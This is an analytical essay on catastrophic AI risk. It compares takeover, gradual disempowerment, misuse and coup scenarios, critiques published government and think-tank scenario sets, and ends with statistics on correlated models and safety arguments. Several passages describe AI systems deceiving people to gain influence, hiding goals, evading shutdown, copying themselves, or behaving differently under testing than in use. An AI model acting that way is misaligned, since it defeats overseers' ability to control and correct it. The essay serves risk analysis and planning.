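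Christiano (2019) combines a slow failure with a sudden one in *What failure looks like*. In the slow one, AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. For instance, police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. In the sudden one, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well because doing so gains them more influence. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster sets off failures in many systems at once, and people cannot recover. Developers may see no clear warning, because fixing small failures early can prevent the medium-sized ones that would have alarmed everybody.

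In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai doubted that any one story could cover most of the risk, and listed others, including AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. Dai also worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the main danger. Carl Shulman pointed to a Vox article that seemed to read the post as ruling out robot armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that readers had misunderstood how the story ends.

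### Misuse and seizure of power

People can also cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they ask. AI Impacts notes that few talented people want to work for a terrorist group, but this limits the group less if AI can do the work. Its list also includes accidents with new weapons or other hazardous technology, which don't fit neatly into any of the five routes.

Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it makes bugs cheap to fix and gives small hospitals the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team. Attackers may still gain in the short run if they adopt AI first. Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as knowledge, but biological weapons may be the one type of weapon of mass destruction for which lack of knowledge is the main obstacle.

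In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the risk of a small group seizing power to be comparable in importance to the risk of AI takeover, and much more neglected. They see the two threats as similar because in both, AI workers and weapons can replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The main difference is whose aims the AI serves. Barak imagines AI tax officials that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to pursue a government's opponents. A coup can also lead to an AI takeover, since plotters who give AI the means to seize a country may be unable to stop it from keeping control.

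### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate species. Narayanan's slides on the paper distinguish between inventing a method, making products from it, and the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Products spread first among early users and continue to spread as people adapt what they do. According to Aalborg University's summary of the argument, the effects take decades and existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

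Barak mentions that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, so early adoption has been fast, but companies and governments could still take more or less time to reorganise around AI. The deeper disagreement is about how capable AI can become. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent, while the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats superintelligence as the main reason for urgency.

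Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but they want policy to make society resilient rather than plan around one superhuman opponent. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, adds that their argument is not an objection to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

### What each account assumes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts routes by features such as intent and the number of agents. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. The table below compares routes on five assumptions that matter to a planner. Some entries are inferences, because few of the works address all five.

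| Account | One actor or many? | Sudden or gradual? | Does AI have its own aims? | Do warning signs come first? | Do ordinary institutions still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Usually one system or a line of successors | Either, with a sudden end | Yes | Perhaps, unless the system hides them | Until AI overpowers them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many | Gradual | Not necessarily | Yes, but prosperity can mask them | In form, with less need for people |
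| Critch's competing companies | Many | Either | Partly, left over from training | Yes, but hard to act on | They fall behind |
| Christiano's sudden failure | Many | Gradual, then sudden | Yes | Small ones, perhaps no clear one | Until automated parts stop obeying |
| Large-scale misuse | One group or many | Usually sudden | No | Many for cyberattacks, few for bioweapons | Yes, under strain |
| Seizure of power | One small group | Either | No, it serves the group | Perhaps, as checks on power weaken | The group captures or bypasses them |
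| Normal technology | Many | Gradual | No | Yes | Yes, if they adapt |

Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a safety case proved that a system never deceives anyone and always follows instructions. That would be a strong answer to the risk of misaligned takeover, but it would not address gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI system does what it was told. Someone planning a coup would also want a perfectly obedient system. The safety case depends on the assumption that harm begins when AI disobeys, and a developer who considered only takeover might never notice that assumption.

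Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. Those figures could look reassuring even while a single deceptive system was preparing to escape from a laboratory.

The slow-spread account challenges the assumption that AI will advance faster than institutions can adapt. It is a weaker argument against gradual disempowerment, because that process could also take decades. Rejecting gradual disempowerment requires arguing that people will keep doing work that the economy and the state need, however good AI becomes.

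### When protection against one route opens another

Barak's essay sorts many safety measures by whether they increase control over AI or distribute it more widely. Limiting the best systems to governments and trusted companies, or restricting open-source models, keeps powerful AI from some terrorists and criminals, but it also gives a few people an advantage over everyone else, including the journalists, courts and legislators who are supposed to watch them. Wide access and openness about what laboratories do make it harder to concentrate power, but they also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

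Barak guesses that if AI goes badly, several lesser problems will have combined. In one example, people blame AI for job losses, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. Only laboratories and security agencies have the best systems. China starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and one of them strikes first while it thinks it is ahead. An analyst who wrote a separate scenario for each route would miss how a ban introduced in response to misuse could help start a war.

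The trade-off is not absolute. Barak notes that checking compliance with a pause in AI development could itself concentrate power, but also that one published plan for a pause includes fully open research and wide access to AI. Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and continued public release with close monitoring. Those views suit a company that sells access to AI, although Barak does not speak for OpenAI or Harvard. The essay illustrates the trade-off but does not measure its size.

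Barak thinks several measures would help in most scenarios: technical safety research, stronger defences such as screening DNA orders, better laws against surveillance, strong AI for oversight bodies, and a fair spread of the economic gains. The case for technical safety research is less clear than the case for the others, because reliable AI is also more useful to a would-be dictator. Barak does not want AI systems to prevent coups by refusing instructions or leaking information, partly because a system inside a classified network would know too little to recognise a coup. Human institutions would have to prevent coups instead, which is why Barak wants them to have strong AI of their own.

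### The review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on AI and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They searched Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 188 unique entries. They chose 110 to read in full, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the other 81 papers, using a shared list of questions.

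Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share expect AI to become conscious or sentient, usually without explaining how. The papers very commonly calculate when disaster will come or how likely it is, and the reviewers think these numbers make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discuss the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the ownership of data centres. The review describes how common these patterns are in words like "many" and "almost no", without giving counts.

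The accounts above answer part of this criticism. Carlsmith's premises concern ability and planning, not consciousness, and gradual disempowerment requires neither sentience nor a sudden leap. Kulveit and colleagues devote most of their paper to the economy, culture and the state, and markets and regulation are central to Critch's story. The review could hardly have covered these works, since Christiano and Critch published theirs as blog posts and *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared after its search. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some views in the field. Jedlička credits the newer accounts with including society, but finds their use of social science superficial.

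The criticism about material limits is harder to answer. One of the few exceptions in the review is a paper by Thorstad, who disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. Thorstad argues that shrinking transistors further is getting harder and that research yields less for the same effort. AI has kept advancing anyway, and Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, but one mathematical result cannot establish that growth will keep accelerating. Barak does discuss electricity supply, though mainly in terms of competition with China.

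Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not prioritise these futures over the way AI is built and used today. Their evidence does not support that conclusion, because an assumption can be true even if nobody has defended it. But it does give scenario writers a reason to state and vary the assumptions they have left out. The table above, for example, has no column for chips, energy or the ownership of data centres, although most of the accounts assume a growing supply of computing power.

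## What do published sets of AI scenarios vary, and what do they all assume?

Since 2023, the British government, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, have published detailed AI scenarios that planners can use instead of building their own. A planner who uses one of these sets also adopts its makers' decisions about what to vary. The scenarios cover a wide range of outcomes, but overlapping groups of people wrote and reviewed them, using much of the same data.

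### How each set came about

The first was the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. In 2023 the office consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Morphological analysis cut these to 13. The experts then voted for the five scenarios they thought most diverse and informative.

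For its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept most of this framework and rewrote the evidence and the stories. It now uses six uncertainties and scores each scenario on them from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 different profiles, of which the office published five:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
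| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

High security means that AI systems mostly do what their operators intend and that misuse is limited. Even in *Slow Burn*, which has the lowest score for capability, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

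The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) began with 25 parameters. The researchers kept nine that they judged to be distinct causes and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers discarded some, sorted the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of 20 experts.

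CFG produced five scenarios with two endings each. AI stays useful but narrow in *Plateau*, and progress is steady but moderate in *Big AI*. A major accident slows development in *Diplomacy*, America and China compete through state-backed projects in *Arms Race*, and AI research becomes fully automated in *Take-off*. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers expected a long standoff, so *Arms Race* now has one ending of each kind. CFG placed the finished scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, to help readers compare them.

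In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants with different mixes of abilities. In one variant, AI reasons well but can't retain anything new it learns, and in another it is of little use outside a computer. The experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but found a wide range of outcomes plausible.

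The scenarios differ mainly in the pace of AI progress, but each pace follows a different kind of curve. Hobbs and colleagues get rough numbers by extrapolating METR's estimates of the longest task AI can complete. If progress stalls, the task length levels off at twice its 2025 value. If it slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last. If it continues, the doubling time stays the same, and if it accelerates, each doubling comes 10 per cent faster. The first curve has a ceiling, the second grows roughly as time to the power 2.6, and the third is exponential. If the first doubling takes seven months, the fourth curve's doubling times, 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + …, add up to 70 months, so it reaches infinity soon after 2030. The set therefore covers some structural uncertainty about progress, but very little about who controls AI or what people do with it.

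*AI 2027* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which later published *AI 2040*, instead tells one detailed story, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues presented as roughly their best guess. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and China steals one of the systems. In late 2027, researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them, and a memo about it leaks. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee keeps using it to stay ahead of China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee goes back to systems whose reasoning humans can read, and a very small group of people keeps control.

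A single story can explain how each event leads to the next in far more detail than a set of five scenarios can. But this story's two endings share everything up to the committee's vote, including the pace of progress, the theft and the race with China, so a reader who doubts any of those gets no alternative.

### What the British changed

The Government Office for Science lists the differences between the two British sets in an annex to the 2026 report, and they show where the first set fell short.

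The office raised the bottom of the range. *AI Disappoints* became *Slow Burn*, because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive, companies would still find new uses for the systems they have. *AI Wild West* became *Open Frontier*, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 because the scenario now describes a slowdown. The office scores capability relative to present AI, which had advanced since the earlier version, so the lower score doesn't mean the AI in the scenario is weaker than before.

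The office also combined *Unpredictable Advanced AI* and *AI on a Knife Edge* into one scenario, *Take-Off*, because both dealt with misaligned systems and they overlapped so much. They overlapped even though experts had chosen the five 2023 scenarios partly for their diversity. Anyone comparing the two by their safety scores would have thought they were far apart, since *AI on a Knife Edge* had a 4 and *Unpredictable Advanced AI* had a 1. The office has given *Take-Off* a 1, which it says reflects the themes more accurately.

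The most interesting change is the new scenario, *Augmented Growth*, which the office added to balance risks with opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved, new jobs appear and the economy booms. This future would have been hard to describe in 2023, because labour displacement was then part of the adoption uncertainty, which put wide use of AI and heavy job losses on the same axis. Peer reviewers' comments prompted the office to separate the two, and *Augmented Growth* scores 4 for adoption and only 2 for displacement. More careful work on the original 32 combinations could not have separated them, because all 32 used the same axes.

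The 2023 range started too low, counted one danger twice and left little room for a good outcome. This judgement relies partly on hindsight, and revising scenarios after three years is good practice. But in the meantime, British government departments were testing their policies against the first set, including a worst case for AI progress that its makers have since dropped.

The OECD set has a similar problem at its lower end. If progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues expect AI in 2030 to complete software tasks of about four hours with a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science reports that AI had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still stall later and at a higher level, which the OECD paper allows for. The middle of the range may also be too low. The Government Office for Science gives a figure of four minutes for March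 2024, which implies that task length doubled about every three months over the next 23 months, while the OECD's "continues" scenario assumes a doubling every seven months.

### If AI can do it, will people use it?

In the table of British scores, no scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this, reasoning that more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. None of its five scenarios shows a future in which capable AI is little used, although the Office says this could happen if access is restricted or if laws, habits and organisations hinder adoption, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

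CFG makes much the same assumption in its choice of parameters, where few readers will look. Its original 25 parameters included rapid uptake of AI and job losses, but it cut both from the core nine as "downstream", because uptake depends heavily on how capable AI is and job losses depend largely on how autonomous it is. Slow adoption of very capable AI therefore can't appear as a separate combination. Hobbs and colleagues say that fast technical progress could coincide with slow adoption, but their scenarios describe only what AI can do.

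That leaves out the future that Narayanan and Kapoor consider normal, in which institutions take decades to absorb a powerful technology. A labour ministry testing a retraining scheme against the British set would find weak AI with few job losses, strong AI with many, and one scenario in which strong AI mostly helps workers. None of the scenarios has employers barely using strong AI for years and then adopting it within months, which could be the hardest case for a retraining scheme.

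*Take-Off* is the only British scenario in which progress accelerates, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, a planner can't tell whether speed, misalignment or international rivalry caused the failure. CFG's set helps in a way that closer study of the British set would not, because its *Take-off* scenario can end either in a loss of control or in what CFG calls a cognitive revolution.

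The Government Office for Science also leaves out any new action by the British government, for the sound reason that officials can't use the scenarios to test policies if the scenarios already include new ones. Oddly, ministers in *Take-Off* do nothing as unemployment rises above recession levels and crowds protest against AI. The office also assumes in every scenario that no regulation, large-scale redistribution or public backlash changes the course of events. Its warnings about harm therefore describe what could happen if nobody responds, and a user who reads them as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

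Users can narrow a set further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios for its own planning and treated high capability as given, reasoning that what matters is how the health system uses advanced AI. It kept *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. That choice is understandable for a department worried about being unprepared, but it can no longer use the set to test whether its plans would waste money if AI progress slowed.

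The five British scenarios also omit a route to catastrophe described earlier, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state, although *Take-Off* gives extreme power to an American public-private partnership. CFG's nine questions cover the lead of one developer over others and of America over China, but not who holds power within a country.

### The worlds that CFG discarded

CFG published four of its exclusions with reasons, which means that outsiders can check them. It discarded:

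- an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, as unrealistic;
- unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because weaker systems make misalignment less critical;
- powerful open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers;
- a developer at least a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China is under a year and no treaty exists, because it considered these incompatible.

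Together, these four rules cut the 512 combinations to 210. Automated AI research occurs in half of the original combinations but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80 per cent, because the first two rules remove only combinations without it. The rules would produce this share even if nobody at CFG believed that automated research was 80 per cent likely. Including *Plateau* in the final scenarios corrected some of this imbalance, but most of the combinations the researchers were choosing from involved automated research.

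CFG rejected the first combination because it thought governments would not make AI a top security priority until AI research was self-reinforcing. Later events count against this. By June 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, countries across the world increasingly treated AI as a matter of national security, American AI companies had military contracts, and China's leading developers were in effect public-private partnerships. Developers were using AI to speed up important parts of their research, but the office knew of few breakthroughs that AI had made possible and still described full automation as a future development. It is debatable whether the rivalry meets CFG's definition, which requires huge projects on both sides aimed at a decisive advantage, but governments did start competing before AI research was automated.

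The second exclusion fits 2026 even less well. The Government Office for Science states that no known method reliably aligns AI systems with what their operators intend. If AI research had not yet met CFG's threshold for automation, the real world combined unsolved alignment with unautomated research, which CFG had excluded. CFG presumably thought such a world was possible but that alignment mattered less in it. The British office's scenario *Open Frontier* conflicts even with that view, because AI never fully automates research in it, yet rogue systems gather resources, avoid being shut down and coordinate large numbers of copies. The scenario also covers much of what the first exclusion removed, including American and Chinese spheres of influence, state cyberattacks and conflict in East Asia.

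CFG left out the third combination to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse deserved the space. It never called the combination unlikely, and the world in mid-2026 looked rather like it. The Government Office for Science reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, and it describes serious misuse, including an espionage campaign that AI mostly carried out by itself. But it reports nothing near CFG's thresholds for large-scale misuse, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. It is unclear whether any open model has passed CFG's threshold for training computation. The omission matters because policymakers are deciding whether to restrict open models, and restriction will look better than it should if every scenario with powerful open models also has a disaster.

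The last exclusion removes worlds in which one company is a year ahead of everybody but America is less than a year ahead of China. These conditions contradict each other if the company is American. But a Chinese company could be the front-runner, and America's lead would then be negative, which satisfies both conditions. Taken literally, the rule removes every world in which a Chinese company pulls far ahead without a treaty. This had not happened by mid-2026, when the leading systems were close together. However, in its outlook for both slow scenarios, the Government Office for Science raises the possibility that China takes the lead after 2030.

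### The same people and the same numbers

These disagreements are reassuring because the British and CFG sets were not independent. Several people contributed to more than one project, and a few organisations supplied data to all three.

| Person or source | British set, 2026 | CFG, 2025 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamish Hobbs | Reviewer or adviser | Adviser | Lead author |
| Dexter Docherty | – | Adviser | Co-author |
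| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Reviewer or adviser | Adviser | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, co-authors of *AI 2027* | – | Advisers | – |
| Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends | Data on computing power, cost and data | Upper limit on computing power, and one adviser | Estimates of how far training can grow |
| METR | Task lengths | Task lengths and a test of AI research skills | Task lengths |

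Kokotajlo influenced the CFG set in three ways. A story he wrote in 2021 helped the researchers decide which parameters to follow, he commented on their drafts, and they took one of their two upper limits on computing power from *AI 2027*. The other limit came from Epoch AI. CFG had left out experts who worked for AI companies so that commercial interests wouldn't affect the result, but this doesn't prevent bias from advisers who already share a view of the future.

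CFG's five scenarios differ in kind, but their estimates of training computation mostly come from one formula with different settings. For each scenario, CFG estimates the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system in each year. In all five, this amount initially grows by between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year, close to the 3.4 in *AI 2027*, and then growth slows at different rates. CFG then adjusts some of the estimates for events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. CFG says that the comparison between scenarios matters more than any single figure, which is fair, but a mistake in the shared formula would affect all five scenarios.

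The British and OECD sets share some wording. If AI progress accelerates, Hobbs and colleagues expect robots to handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles", and the Government Office for Science uses the same words in *Take-Off*. The office lists the OECD paper among its references and Hobbs among its experts, and its three levels of capability correspond closely to the OECD's upper three. Where both sets describe similar AI systems in 2030, they are mostly repeating one description rather than reaching it independently.

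Some of the links between these sources are circular. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had help from the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Their paper then contributed to the 2026 edition of that report, which the British office cites as evidence. A claim could seem better supported each time one of these sources repeats it, although there is no known example of this.

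Reference lists don't show every connection. *Take-Off* and *AI 2027* both include an AI system with hidden goals, a race with China in which safety comes second, and a leaked memo about the system's behaviour, but the Government Office for Science doesn't cite *AI 2027*. The office may have drawn on it anyway, or both scenarios may have drawn on ideas already common among AI safety researchers. Either way, the resemblance is weak evidence that such a future is likely.

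Much of this overlap is reasonable, because few people study the future of AI full time and a project that avoided all of them would probably be worse. Epoch AI and METR also collect data that nobody else has. But all three sets rely on Epoch AI for how far computing power can grow by 2030. The Government Office for Science gives a reason to expect slower growth, that data centres and new systems take longer and longer to develop, but that estimate also comes from Epoch AI. To test the assumption, a planner would need an estimate based on different data, such as electricity connections or orders for chip-making equipment, rather than another scenario set that cites the same figures.

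## When do several models beat one?

Several models beat one when they are wrong in different ways. The British, CFG and OECD scenario sets rely on the same figures for computing power, so together they provide less evidence than three sets based on different figures would. A short calculation shows roughly how much less. The same reasoning applies to arguments that an AI system is safe. Deciding what to conclude when models agree is harder, and philosophers of science have argued about it since the 1960s.

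### What disagreement adds to an average

Suppose three forecasting models estimate the year in which AI systems will be able to do all AI research by themselves. They give 2028, 2030 and 2031, and the right answer turns out to be 2032. The forecasts are four, two and one years out, so their squared errors are 16, 4 and 1, which average 7. The average forecast is about 2029.7, and its squared error is only 5.44. The difference of 1.56 equals the spread of the forecasts, meaning the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. This is true of any set of forecasts:

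squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in the mid-1990s, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof. Each model's error is the error of the average plus the model's difference from the average. Squaring that sum produces two squares and a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the models because differences from an average always do. The proof also works for a weighted average.

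The squared error of the average forecast can't be larger than the models' average squared error, because the spread is never negative. The average forecast can easily do worse than the best model, though. The forecast of 2031 was off by only one year, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the best.

If the 2031 forecast were 2038 instead, it would be six years too late, and the average squared error would rise from 7 to 18.67. But the spread would also be 18.67, so the average forecast would be exactly right at 2032. The poor forecast improves the average because it is too late while the other two are too early.

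Wild forecasts aren't valuable in themselves. The spread doesn't depend on the truth (*Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, 2022). If the right answer had been 2029, the second set would have had the same large spread, but its average would have been off by three years, compared with eight months for the first set. An unusual forecast improves the average only if it adds more to the spread than to the average squared error.

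The identity also covers probabilities, as *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) explains. If two models give an event a 20 and a 60 per cent chance and it happens, their squared errors average 0.40. The combined forecast of 40 per cent has a squared error of 0.36, and the difference of 0.04 is the spread of the two forecasts. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the result to other measures of error, each with its own way of averaging. A forecaster can find out which model contributes most by removing each one in turn and measuring how much worse the best combination of the remaining models performs.

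### How many models are ten models worth?

The identity needs the truth, which a planner doesn't have yet. What a planner can do is estimate how far the models' errors move together. Suppose that each of n models has errors that average zero over many questions, with variance σ² (the average squared error), and that every pair of models has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is then nσ² for the individual models plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore its variance by n²:

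variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With m fully independent models, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent models. As more models are added, the equivalent number of independent models approaches 1/ρ, so with this correlation it never exceeds about 3.3.

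| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If 30 per cent of each model's error variance comes from something common to all of them, such as the same estimate of chip supply, their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging shrinks the other 70 per cent but leaves the common part unchanged, which limits how much adding models can help. If each model is typically five years out, the average of ten independent models is typically 1.6 years out. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten models is typically 3.0 years out, and adding more models cannot bring that below 2.7.

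In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that, for information sources in general, the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources depend on one another. It is therefore usually better to look for a different kind of model before another of the same kind. Three models with a correlation of 0.1 are worth nearly as much as ten with a correlation of 0.3.

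A planner who knows which of two models is more accurate can sometimes still do better by averaging them equally than by using the better one alone. If their errors are independent, averaging helps as long as the worse model's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better model's. The limit falls to 1.23 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 1.05 times if the correlation is 0.9. So a planner can gain by averaging in a rough model built on separate data, but probably not by averaging in a slightly worse copy of the better model.

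These formulas assume that the errors average zero. If every model's forecast tends to be three years too early, that adds nine to the expected squared error however many models there are. The correlation between errors is also hard to estimate. Researchers can measure it for language models, which can answer thousands of questions with known outcomes, but a model that forecasts AI in 2035 has little or no track record. So a planner has to judge the correlation from what the models have in common, and should try several values.

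### When the argument itself may be wrong

A single risk model can give an extremely small number, and that number may say little about the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

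P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Also suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total.

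The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe how the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion a year, but the operators had been relying on an unsound argument without knowing it.

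The correction matters much less when the estimated risk is large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If a risk model's estimate is 10 per cent and the model has a one in ten chance of being flawed, the correction lowers the overall risk to 9 per cent if a flaw would mean no danger, and raises it to 14 per cent if a flaw would mean even odds of disaster. But the risk claimed in a safety case for an AI system may well be very low. If the claimed risk is one in a million, the safety case has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the overall risk is about one in a thousand.

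A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. In 2008, physicists gave three reasons why the Large Hadron Collider would not produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Several theories imply that such a black hole would decay at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones here. If it were stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each reason covers the case in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues considered the three reasons together much stronger than any one alone, but they wanted further analysis because all the theories involved might be inadequate.

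How much a second argument helps depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose a developer argues that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a disaster, and also that monitors would catch it if it tried. If each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent chance that both are flawed.

Now suppose both arguments assume that the system behaves in tests as it would in use, and that this premise is false 5 per cent of the time. For each argument to fail about 10 per cent of the time, it must have a separate flaw in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). Both then fail with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 per cent. Adding a third argument of the same quality that uses the same premise reduces the chance that all of them fail only to 5.0 per cent. Adding a much weaker argument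 instead, with a 30 per cent chance of being flawed for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 1.6 per cent.

Even 5.3 per cent may understate the problem. A system that behaves differently in tests may be hiding something, which makes a disaster more likely than an ordinary error in the analysis would. The shared premise makes the two arguments more likely to fail together, and they would do so when the developer most needs one of them to hold.

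### Can false models agree on something true?

Every model simplifies, so every model is strictly false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem differently. He summed up this approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

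Levins uses three models to support the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One model allows only a few distinct environments, another allows a continuous range, and the third adds simple genetics, which the first two ignore. Levins also describes two quite different models whose agreement is misleading. Both imply that a species which reproduces faster will have a smaller average population. But in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an unintended effect of how the growth rate was defined. Adding deaths from an outside predator can reverse the result.

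Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to treating agreement among models as evidence. If we know that at least one model in a group is true, anything all the models imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't guarantee that the shared result is true. Levins's models also share an assumption by design, so they aren't independent, and that assumption could be the reason they agree.

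Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that the purpose of the method is to find out what follows from the common assumption. If a core assumption leads to the same result whatever a scientist adds to it, the result depends on the core. Whether the result is true then depends on whether the core is true, which scientists have to determine by observation.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) makes this more precise with models of predators and prey. In the simplest, prey multiply at rate r, predators catch them at rate a and turn each catch into b new predators, and predators die at rate m. The average populations are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so predators decline and, surprisingly, prey increase. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, changing r from 1 to 0.8 and m from 0.5 to 0.7 takes the averages from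 ten of each to eight predators and 14 prey. Adding a limit of 100 on the number of prey removes the original model's endless cycles, but predators still fall, from 9 to about 6.9, and prey rise from 10 to 14.

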